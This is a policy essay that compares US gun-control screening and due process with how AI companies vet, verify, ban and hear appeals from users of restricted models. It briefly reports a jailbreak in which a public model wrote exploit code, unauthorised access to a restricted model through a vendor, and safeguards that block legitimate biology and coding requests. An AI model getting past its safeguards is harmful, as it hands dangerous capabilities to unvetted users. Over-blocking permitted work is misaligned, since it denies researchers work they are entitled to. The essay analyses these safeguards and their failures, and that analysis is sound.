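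A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference.

A licence of this kind controls the safeguards around a model, not the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is open to the public. Anyone who can get past Fable's safeguards gains some of the capabilities the verification programme is meant to restrict, which is why the "jailbreak" in the June dispute mattered so much.

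### Biology

The biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation also promises to control the risk from its own staff, name someone to oversee access, and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is available for more advanced work.

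*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for vetting through institutions. Universities and laboratories already check people when they hire them, train them and review their experiments for safety, so an AI company can use those checks instead of inventing its own. The proposal borrows from banks, which verify a customer at the start and then monitor the account. An AI company would need monitoring to catch verified users who drift into misuse, and verified identities so that investigators can find out who was responsible.

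Setting up vetted access late also causes problems. In August 2026 Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development and the company was setting up an access programme with the US government. Scientists with ordinary reasons to ask such questions had no approved way to do so. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos through a verification programme for their field.

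### What vetting can establish

| Programme | Who may apply | What the company looks at |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Identity, risk, intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same, plus separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | ID or business registration, description of the work |
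| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The above, plus accreditation, certificates or a record of past work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, a purpose that fits the institution |

Identity is the easiest of these to check, since a company can compare a face with a passport. Employment is a little harder, but business registers and company email domains help. To judge purpose, the company has to rely mostly on the applicant's own description, and a test report or client reference can only show that the applicant has done legitimate work before.

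These checks do not reveal intent. Anthropic forbids requests with "stated malicious intent" in every tier, but that rule catches only people who announce their plans. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had a job, a purpose and permission. The checks can still deter attackers, who would have to build a false career or recruit someone with a real one.

Unauthorised users can also get in through careless people around a vetted organisation. A handful of people in a private online group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Arab News (*Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). They had been using it regularly for two weeks when the story appeared, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them was a third-party contractor.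 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' systems, which suggests that it had not detected the group on its own.

Outsiders reached the company's most closely restricted model, which had about 50 approved partners, within a day. Nobody is known to have been harmed. Limits on contractors' accounts and monitoring for unfamiliar users might have prevented the access, but identity checks on the partners would not have.

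### A list of the banned or a list of the approved

Federal gun law uses a blacklist, which bars certain categories of people, whereas a whitelist allows only approved people. The main argument for a whitelist is that most people planning a cyberattack or a biological attack have no relevant conviction and would pass a blacklist check, but many would struggle to show that they work for a hospital's security team.

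The main argument against whitelists is the number of honest people who have to go through them, which depends on how much the whitelist covers. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 200,000 need an advanced hacking capability, and vetting wrongly refuses one honest applicant in a hundred. If everybody must pass vetting to use the service, about a million honest people lose access. If only the 200,000 have to apply, about 2,000 are refused, and they can still use the ordinary model. The same reasoning supports licensing access to Ebola samples but not to microscopes.

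A whitelist therefore suits a capability that is very dangerous, that few people need, and that the company can separate from the model's other capabilities. Advanced exploit development and some laboratory work on pathogens nearly meet these conditions. Advice on planning a shooting does not, because the information is ordinary and the people who ask for it have no relevant profession that a company could verify.

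A whitelist also works only while the capability is scarce. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. After that, a whitelist mostly affects whether defenders get the tools from a careful company or have to go elsewhere, so its main value is the head start it gives defenders.

### Whom the vetting leaves out

The requirements favour large, well-known organisations. A bank can show that it has an audit certificate, a named testing team and staff who work on company devices. A self-taught researcher who finds flaws in the evenings may be just as skilled and honest, but cannot apply for the upper tiers at either company. This matters for security as well as fairness, since volunteers maintain some of the open-source software that banks depend on. Anthropic admits individual maintainers and bug hunters to its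 lowest tier, which includes Mythos, so they are better off there than under OpenAI's current rules.

Foreigners face extra obstacles. OpenAI does not offer its programme in every region, and Forrester notes that hardware keys may be impossible to buy in some countries, which would unintentionally exclude people there. After the June nationality order, the first customers to regain access to Mythos 5 were American organisations. Glasswing's foreign partners show that vetting can work across borders, but Anthropic chose them, and most provided critical infrastructure.

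The company that supplies the model also decides who may use it. OpenAI chooses the criteria and reviews each request, although it wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed objective criteria and automated checks instead. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days with better evidence, but it can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. By contrast, if the police refuse someone a gun licence, that person can challenge the refusal in court.

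Companies also make mistakes in running these programmes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue access from the individuals affected, and apologised. It told them to apply again but did not promise approval.

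## Checking identity at the point of access

Category bans, red-flag orders and licences all depend on someone recognising a barred person who asks for a gun or an account. Gun dealers have a national database to help them, but it has failed when records arrived late or not at all. AI companies can confirm that a face matches a passport, but they have almost no records to check the name against.

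### What happens at the gun counter

A buyer at a licensed dealer fills in federal Form 4473 with a name, address, date of birth and country of citizenship. He also answers yes-or-no questions based on the federal prohibition categories, such as whether he has a felony conviction or uses marijuana. A false answer is a felony. The dealer looks at a government photo ID and sends the buyer's details to the FBI or, in some states, to a state agency for a background check.

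The system searches three sets of records: criminal histories, a file of arrest warrants and protection orders, and its own index of people whom courts and agencies have reported as barred. If the buyer is not a citizen, the FBI also searches immigration records. The dealer then gets an answer of proceed, delayed or denied, but never learns the reason. About nine in ten checks produce an answer while the buyer is still in the shop.

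The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted about 3 million denials among 197 million applications between 1994 and 2015, or 1.5%. Denied buyers usually face no further consequences. The Government Accountability Office found that federal checks led to about 112,000 denials in the 2017 fiscal year, and that federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases from them by the middle of 2018. The threat of prison for lying on the form therefore can't deter many prohibited buyers, so stopping them depends almost entirely on the database.

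If the FBI's answer is "delayed", the dealer may complete the sale after three business days. Since 2022 the FBI can take up to ten business days when a buyer under 21 may have a disqualifying juvenile record. These deadlines exist because the FBI could otherwise block a lawful purchase by not answering, but they also let some prohibited people get guns. When the FBI finds the disqualifying record too late, it asks ATF to get the gun back. It made more than 4,000 such requests in 2016.

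### Charleston and Sutherland Springs

In April 2015 a 21-year-old man tried to buy a pistol from a shop in West Columbia, South Carolina. The FBI examiner saw that he had recently been arrested on a drug charge. An arrest alone does not bar a purchase, but according to the police report he had admitted possessing the drug, which would have been enough to refuse him as an unlawful drug user. The examiner never saw the report, because the state's record named the wrong police agency. She asked the county sheriff's office, which told her that the case belonged to the city of Columbia. She then contacted the police in West Columbia, a different city, which had no such case. Three business days passed and the dealer sold him the gun. In June he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

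The FBI had a copy of the report all along in another database that examiners did not use for gun checks. In 2021 the Justice Department agreed to pay $88 million to survivors and the families of the dead.

The background check failed before the shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, because of a missing record, not a delay. In 2012 a court-martial convicted an airman of assaulting his wife and her young son, which barred him for life from having guns. The Air Force never sent his fingerprints or the outcome of the case to the FBI. Licensed dealers ran the check, got permission to proceed, and sold him guns. In November 2017 he killed 26 people at a church there, counting an unborn child.

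The Pentagon's inspector general reported a month later that the armed services had failed to send the FBI the final outcome for 31% of 2,502 convicted offenders in 2015 and 2016. The Fix NICS Act of 2018 makes federal agencies certify twice a year whether they are sending their records.

A longer deadline could have stopped the Charleston sale but would not have helped in the Sutherland Springs case, where the FBI had no reason to delay approval. Such a check depends on records from thousands of courts, police forces and military bases that have other duties, and neither the dealer nor the buyer can tell when one of them has forgotten to send a record.

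### Effects on death rates

The economists Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook published the best-known study of the Brady Act in 2000. When the law took effect in 1994, 32 states had to start checking handgun buyers, while the other 18 and the District of Columbia already had similar rules. Ludwig and Cook compared the two groups from 1985 to 1997 and found no significant difference in how homicide rates changed. The one clear effect was that the gun suicide rate among people aged 55 or over fell by 0.92 per 100,000 in the 32 states relative to the others.

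Most of that fall came in states that had introduced a waiting period along with the check, so it looks more like an effect of the delay than of the screening. Until the instant system opened in 1998, the Brady Act made buyers in many states wait up to five business days.

The study could have missed a real effect on homicide. Traffickers buy guns in states with weak rules and sell them in states with strict ones, so the Brady Act may have cut the supply of guns to both groups of states, and comparing the two would hide that benefit. The Act also did not cover sales between private individuals.

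California closed that gap in 1991, when it extended checks to private sales and began refusing people with violent misdemeanour convictions. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) compared the state with a synthetic control and found no net change in gun homicide over the next ten years. Gun suicides fell, but other suicides fell by a similar amount, so the laws probably did not cause the fall.

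This is compatible with the lower rate of gun and violent crime that Garen Wintemute's team found among the people California refused. That study included fewer than a thousand of them, and the state had almost 3,000 gun homicides a year, so even a large improvement in their behaviour would make no noticeable difference to the state total.

RAND rates the evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicide as "moderate", despite Ludwig and Cook's null result. This is partly because later research examined which records the checks search. Bisakha Sen and Anantachai Panjamapirom found in 2012 that gun homicide was lower in states whose checks covered restraining orders and fugitives. They could not rule out that other differences between the states explained this, but it makes sense that checks that cover more records would be more effective. RAND has found the evidence on private-sale checks inconclusive.

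### Showing a passport to a chatbot company

Anthropic asks only some Claude users for ID, for instance when they try to use certain capabilities. They need a phone with a camera and a physical ID that is undamaged and in date. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots, digital driving licences and student cards, and it may ask for a live selfie. Someone verifying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

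An outside vendor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or train models on them. Because failures usually come from a bad photo, users who fail get several more tries and can then ask Anthropic for help.

OpenAI publishes much less about its ordinary checks. In *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it tells users that it occasionally needs proof that they are eligible, such as a copy of a government ID, and that it makes no exceptions.

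These checks resemble only the part of a gun sale in which the dealer looks at the buyer's driving licence. The dealer then searches criminal records, but the AI company has no equivalent records to search, so a man convicted of attempted murder would pass if he had a valid passport.

Verification still makes a ban harder to escape. If both of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT accounts had required a document and a live selfie, OpenAI could have matched them, unless she had borrowed or faked an identity. But OpenAI would have had to verify her before the ban, when she was an ordinary user of an ordinary product.

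### The order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the "jailbreak" that alarmed the government came from a report by researchers at Amazon. Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one.

On the Friday evening, the government used export-control law to bar every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

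The order was also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's past position. The department had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely on an American server without downloading it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

To comply without cutting off Americans, Anthropic would have had to learn the nationality of hundreds of millions of people within an hour and a half. An email address does not show nationality, and an IP address gives only a rough location, so relying on it would have admitted a French student in Boston and excluded an American in Paris. The documents Anthropic accepts for verification would not have been enough either, because most American driving licences do not state citizenship and only about half of Americans have a passport. The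 company switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks going through Amazon's report with the government. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which now go to Opus 4.8 instead.

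Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

The fix that Anthropic describes had nothing to do with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Officials may have had unpublished reasons to fear foreign users in particular, such as hostile intelligence services. But if the technique was dangerous, it was dangerous in American hands too, and the government let foreigners return once the classifier blocked it. Banning foreign nationals was the wrong way to address a flaw in a safeguard, and the company had no check to enforce the ban.

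HSF Kramer reports that during the suspension Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. Other developers have the same incentive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their users. A company that expects another order with a 90-minute deadline would have to ask all its users for their nationality in advance, so even the threat of a ban on some users can reduce everyone's privacy.

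The order also hurt businesses unrelated to any security concern. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, alleging that losing the models had significantly damaged its work.

### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Customers who rent compute bypass these checks, so cloud companies would have to screen those customers. This screening would be modeled on banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who owns an account and report suspicious activity.

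In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies apply know-your-customer checks only to customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold. They measured compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's chips perform, and suggested a starting threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that level. Regulators would revise the threshold as better training methods reduced the compute needed for the same result.

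A cloud company could apply the rule without looking at its customers' data, because it bills by the hour for each chip and can work out the total from that. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and ending access for anyone who reached it without completing the checks. Customers would have to identify their company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or hold at least a quarter of it), and say broadly what the compute was for. The cloud company would verify this against official registries and tell the government about any customer who fitted a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk included being on a sanctions list, having funding of unclear origin, and requesting far more compute than leading models normally need.

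They also drew two warnings from banking. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several cloud companies, although this would be harder than splitting cash because training works best on thousands of chips wired together in one place. Most banks also ignored their reporting duty for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

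The Commerce Department proposed a much wider rule in January 2024, with no spending threshold for identity checks. American cloud companies would have had to verify every foreign customer, even for a free trial, and make their foreign resellers do the same. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, lists what they would collect: names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers, email addresses, and the IP address and time of each login. They would have kept these records for at least two years after the account closed.

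Separately, a cloud company would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer that it knew could be training a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The law firm DWT (2024) put the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the maximum prison term for wilful breaches at 20 years.

The department could also have ordered cloud companies to refuse service to particular foreigners, or to everyone in a particular country. It would first have had to issue a written determination and give the companies at least 180 days to act on it, compared with the 90 minutes it gave Anthropic two years later.

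The rule stalled, and AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the main business lobby, had called KYC requirements costly, burdensome for small businesses and "ineffective at reducing abuse" of cloud services at scale. The rule rested on two executive orders. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for its AI reporting duty, but the other, from his own first term, remained in force.

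The government has since concentrated on chips and on China. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the buyer ran "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This left the screening to a customer with little reason to be strict.

In November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule on remote use. Since 2009 it had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could lawfully rent one in a third country. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies getting round the chip restrictions in this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they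 will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that they must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines the speed of the chips with the precision of their arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip, the standard choice for AI in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster points out that linked data centres count together, which should make it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up the computing.

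### Why compute checks miss a lone misuser

A large training run is unusually easy to check because it needs hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, the customer normally negotiates with a sales team, and few organisations can pay for it. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below or well above their threshold, and hardly any near it.

Someone who wants help with an attack only needs to use a finished model, through a subscription or on a rented machine. A server with eight H100 chips, enough to run many open-weight models, comes to about 1% of the limit in the November rule. Thresholds set for training runs would not cover this use, and any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover millions of students, start-ups and hospital researchers.

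Egan and Heim acknowledged that their scheme did not cover the compute used to run finished models, and that some smaller, specialised models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. They argued that lowering the threshold to cover everything would collect too much information to be useful.

| | Federal gun check | Claude identity check | Compute check proposed by Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
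| Who goes through it | Every buyer at a licensed dealer | Users whom Anthropic prompts | Customers near a very high threshold |
| What they provide | Photo ID and a signed form | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Company papers, owners, purpose |
| What the checker searches | Criminal, court and immigration records | The document itself | Company registries, sanctions and export lists |
| If doubt remains | The dealer may sell after three business days | The user tries again or asks for help | Access ends at the threshold |

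The 2024 rule covered small accounts, so it would have come closer to reaching someone misusing AI alone. But it exempted American customers, so an American planning an attack at home would have had to show only that he was American.

### One gun database and many ban lists

All licensed gun dealers check buyers against the same federal records, but an AI company's ban applies only to that company's own services. A shared ban list would close this gap.

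Companies already pool information about some other users. Since 2023, Meta, Google, Discord, Snap and others have exchanged email addresses and usernames linked to child sexual exploitation through Lantern, an industry programme. Each company is supposed to investigate for itself before acting on a tip. Many American banks consult ChexSystems, a private agency with records of customers whose accounts other banks closed. Federal credit-reporting law lets those customers see and dispute their files.

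Egan and Heim warned that sharing lists of cloud customers could break American antitrust law, though the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to. Egan and Heim also pointed to a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without learning anything about the rest. The 2024 cloud rule would have rewarded companies for joining a consortium that used such methods.

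The harder problem is deciding what goes on the list. The gun database mostly holds convictions, court orders and other official findings, whereas an AI company's ban may rest on a reviewer's reading of a conversation. If companies share their bans, a person banned on one company's suspicion is shut out of the whole industry. Suppose that five companies each wrongly ban one user in 10,000, and that their mistakes are unrelated. With separate lists, a wrongly banned person loses one service and keeps the other four. With a shared list, about five people in 10,000 lose all five, or 50,000 out of 100 million.

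For some people on a ban list, a leak would be worse than the exclusion. The list would name people whom a company once suspected of planning a murder, including some who were only writing a thriller. Outside vendors are a weak point. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer-service contractor and might have taken ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted in appeals about their age. The gun system limits this risk by destroying approved buyers' identifying details within 24 hours, but it has to keep the records of barred people, as would any ban list.

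A shared list would not catch many people without universal ID checks. The gun database works because every buyer at a licensed shop shows identification. OpenAI could not recognise the Tumbler Ridge attacker when she came back to its own service, so another company would have had little chance of recognising her from only an email address. To make the list work for ordinary chat accounts, companies would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people to find a very small number of dangerous ones, which would not be worthwhile.

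A shared denial list looks more promising for vetted-access programmes. Their members number in the thousands, have already shown an ID, and can use the most dangerous capabilities on offer. If OpenAI expelled someone from its cyber programme for attacking a real target, Anthropic would have good reason to want to know before giving the same person Mythos. A list restricted to proven misuse of that kind might hold a few hundred names, each with an expiry date. An independent body could hold the list and answer queries as the FBI does, with proceed, delayed or denied, so that the company asking would not learn what the applicant was accused of.

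## Due process for people who are denied

A person on such a list would want to know who put them there and how to get off it. The US Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure, called due process, when it takes away someone's liberty or property. That requirement doesn't apply to private companies, which make most decisions to deny people access to AI.

### What a fair procedure contains

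Due process typically means notice of the decision and a chance to be heard by someone neutral, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*. A fuller procedure also gives the person a lawyer and the reasons for the denial in time to answer them, and it limits how long the proceedings and the restriction can last. It lets people regain access if the government denied them by mistake or if they are no longer dangerous.

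The decision-maker also needs a standard of proof. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard that requires only specific facts supporting the suspicion. Probable cause, which some states call "reasonable cause", requires somewhat more. A preponderance of the evidence means the claim is more likely true than not, and clear and convincing evidence means it is highly probable. Only criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

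The government owes more or fewer of these protections depending on what it is taking away. In 1972 it stopped the disability payments of a Virginia man, George Eldridge, who argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and set out a test that courts still use. Judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge lost mainly because the decision to stop his payments rested on doctors' written reports, so an earlier hearing would have added little, and because he could have a full hearing later and get back pay if he won.

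The test is roughly a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a government list names 10,000 people, 500 of them by mistake, and a $3,000 hearing for each person would cut the mistakes to 200. The hearings would cost $30 million, or $100,000 for each wrongly listed person they cleared. That is hard to justify if the person has lost a chat account and can open another elsewhere, but it might be reasonable if the list kept people out of their profession for years.

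### How much proof a red-flag order takes

Like Connecticut, most states accept weaker evidence for an emergency order than for a final one. The table shows the standards in the six states whose petitions Barnard and colleagues studied.

| State | Emergency order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| California | Reasonable cause if the police ask, substantial likelihood if others do | Clear and convincing evidence |
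| Colorado | Preponderance of the evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Connecticut | Probable cause | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Florida | Reasonable cause | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Maryland | Reasonable grounds | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Washington | Reasonable cause | Preponderance of the evidence |

New Jersey, Massachusetts and Hawaii also issue final orders on a preponderance of the evidence. Oregon requires clear and convincing evidence from the start, but its ex parte order lasts a year unless the person asks for a hearing within 30 days. Someone who misses the deadline, perhaps because he is in crisis, can still ask once for a hearing to end the order, but must then prove that he is no longer dangerous.

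Even under the higher standard, the judge has to be sure only that the person poses a significant danger, not that he would otherwise have hurt someone. A judge who is almost certain that a man has a one in twenty chance of killing himself or someone else could issue the order on good evidence, although most such men would have done neither.

### The civil-liberties objections

The Rhode Island branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which does not campaign for gun rights, opposed the state's proposed red-flag law in 2018. It objected that a court could take away people's property and rights because of a crime they might commit, without accusing them of having committed one. It feared that police would use the law against people whose only offence was overheated political talk online, and it wanted the state to provide lawyers for people facing orders. Other critics object to the ex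 parte stage, when the judge hears only the accusation. Serving the order can also be deadly. In November 2018 police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, went to Gary Willis's home before dawn with an order and shot him dead in a struggle over his gun.

Supporters reply that judges have long issued emergency orders against domestic abusers in the same way, and that the delay is short. A man who loses his guns for two weeks by mistake can get them back, but a suicide is irreversible. Lying in a petition is a crime, and judges in the six states refused more than a fifth of the final orders they considered. Most courts have upheld the laws. A New York trial judge struck down the state's law in 2022 because it allowed a judge to disarm someone without a doctor's opinion, but an appeal court upheld it in a different case in 2024.

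These are good answers to the objection about emergency orders, but not to the one about lawyers. Police officers file most petitions and do so repeatedly, while the person they file against has probably never been through such a hearing. Colorado provides that person with a lawyer, which shows that a state can fix this without giving up the orders.

### Challenging a refusal and regaining gun rights

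A buyer who fails a background check can ask the FBI for the reason, and FBI rules require an answer within five business days. The buyer can then challenge the record, usually by sending fingerprints to prove that it belongs to someone else. The Fix NICS Act of 2018 gives the FBI 60 days to decide. If the challenge fails, the buyer can sue. People who are repeatedly mistaken for someone else can ask the FBI to keep their details on file, so that their next purchase goes through.

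People don't get a hearing before they are refused, and under the reasoning in *Mathews v. Eldridge* they don't need one when the refusal rests on a criminal conviction. Documents can establish whether a court convicted someone, but not whether that person will use a gun or an AI model to kill people.

People whom the law correctly bars from having guns have had little chance of regaining their rights since 1992, when Congress stopped funding reviews of their applications. The statute provides for relief for applicants who are unlikely to endanger public safety, and lets a federal court review a denial. Thomas Bean, a Texas gun dealer, applied after he was convicted in Mexico for having ammunition in his car. The federal firearms bureau returned his application unread because it had no money to process it. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court held that failing to act on an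 application was not a denial, which means a government can prevent an appeal by never making a decision.

In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi restored gun rights to ten people without waiting for the Justice Department's proposed rule to take effect. One was the actor Mel Gibson, who had a domestic violence conviction. Elizabeth Oyer, until then the department's pardon attorney, said it had fired her after she declined to recommend Gibson, which the department denied. Whoever is right, restoring rights without published criteria favours people whom officials have heard of.

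### *Rahimi* and *Hemani*

Two recent Supreme Court decisions limit whom the government may disarm. In 2020 a Texas court issued a restraining order against Zackey Rahimi, who had assaulted his girlfriend in a parking lot and fired a gun as she got away. He had notice of the hearing and did not contest the order. When police later found guns in his home, prosecutors charged him under section 922(g)(8), which bans people under domestic-violence restraining orders from possessing guns.

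In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the federal ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. It held that the Second Amendment allows the government to temporarily disarm a person whom a court has found to be a credible threat to someone else's physical safety. The Court rejected the government's broader argument that it could disarm anyone who was not "responsible". The decision relied partly on old surety laws, which required a person who threatened violence to post a bond or go to jail.

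Ali Hemani's case had no such finding. According to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Hemani* (2026), federal agents searched his family's home in 2022 on suspicion of terrorism-related activity. He handed over a gun and told them he used marijuana about every other day. More than six months later, the government charged him only with having the gun as an unlawful drug user, which carries up to 15 years in prison. It did not argue that his drug use had ever made him dangerous.

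All nine justices agreed that the prosecution could not stand, though two did not join the majority opinion. The government compared its ban to early laws on "habitual drunkards". Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, replied that those laws covered people whose drinking had left them unable to run their own lives, and that they usually required some proceeding first. But the ban took away a drug user's gun rights without any process beforehand.

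The Supreme Court's narrow ruling did not cast doubt on the bans for felons or for people committed to mental institutions, because those people have already been through a court or a similar process. The Court also left open whether the government could prosecute a drug user if it proved that that particular user was dangerous.

Red-flag laws fare reasonably well under both decisions, since a judge makes a finding about one person and the order expires. The ex parte stage is more open to challenge. Opponents can quote Gorsuch's remark that historical laws usually provided some process before people lost their liberties, "even temporarily". Defenders can reply that putting sworn evidence before a judge is a process. The Court has not yet decided the question.

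Neither decision binds a government that restricts AI, because there is no Second Amendment right to use a chatbot. They are still relevant as examples of how the Court reacts to a ban based on group membership, without any finding about the individual.

### Denial by secret list

The No Fly List is closer to what an AI denial list might look like, because it relies on intelligence about what people may do. The FBI's Terrorist Screening Center decides who goes on it, and airlines do not let those people board. For years the government would not tell people whether they were listed.

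In 2010, ten people who had been turned away at airports sued over the No Fly List. Judge Anna Brown's *Opinion and Order* (2014) describes what happened to the plaintiffs. Steven Washburn, an Air Force veteran, got home from Europe by taking five flights to Juárez, Mexico, and walking across the border. Stephen Persaud spent five days on a boat and four on a train to reach California for the birth of his child. FBI agents told another veteran, Ibraheim Mashal, that they would take him off the list if he became an informant.

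The government argued that it had not taken away the plaintiffs' right to travel, because they could still go by other means. Judge Brown disagreed, reasoning that due process applied even though some other ways to travel remained, and that most trips abroad had no realistic substitute for flying. She also found that the list harmed people's reputations by marking them as suspected terrorists in front of airline staff and other passengers. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, due process protects a person's reputation when the government damages it while also taking away some legal right.

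In *Latif v. Holder*, Brown then held that the procedure for getting off the list was unconstitutional. *Court Demands New Procedures for Challenging No-Fly List Determinations* (Danzer 2014) gives an overview of the ruling. Until then, travellers who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. Under new rules from 2015, the government tells listed travellers that they are on the list. On request, it names the criterion they meet and sometimes adds an unclassified summary of the evidence. They can reply in writing, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which they can challenge in a federal appeals court.

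In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld the new procedure for the four plaintiffs still on the list. It accepted reasonable suspicion as the standard and held that criteria are not too vague merely because they involve predicting future crimes. The government had told one man only that it had concerns about "the nature and purpose" of a trip he made to Yemen, and the judges reviewed the rest of the evidence against him in secret. They stressed that the allegations were unproven and declined to say whether the same procedure would be adequate in another case.

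The ACLU (2019), which represented the men, said the decision let the government hide behind exaggerated claims of secrecy. None of the four had ever been charged with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years. The length of the bans is a fair complaint, because a weak standard of proof is easier to defend for a two-week emergency order than for a ban with no end date.

For AI, much would depend on whether the person could still use other models. If the government barred someone from one company's models, it could argue that others were available, with more justification than it had when it argued that people barred from flying could travel by ship. A list that bound every American developer would be much more like the No Fly List.

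### Appealing to the company

When OpenAI or Anthropic bans someone, that person's rights come mainly from a contract the company wrote. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms for Americans sent most disputes to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and a year's payments, which is less than a lawyer would cost.

Both companies accept appeals. OpenAI told users in April 2026 that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which suggests it may not review them with an open mind. Anthropic asks users who think it banned them wrongly to fill in a form, and its Safeguards team investigates. The table compares these two processes, as the companies describe them, with the final hearing for a red-flag order.

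| | Red-flag hearing | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Court papers, before the hearing | At the time of the ban | Not described |
| Reasons | The petition and its evidence | No commitment to give details | General examples, such as repeated violations |
| Hearing | In person, in court | Appeal to the company | Appeal form |
| Who decides | A judge | OpenAI | Anthropic's Safeguards team |
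| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing in most states | None stated | None stated |
| Lawyer | Allowed, occasionally provided | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Time limit | Usually a year at most | None stated | None stated |
| Way back | Expiry, or an earlier request to the court | Appeal | Appeal |

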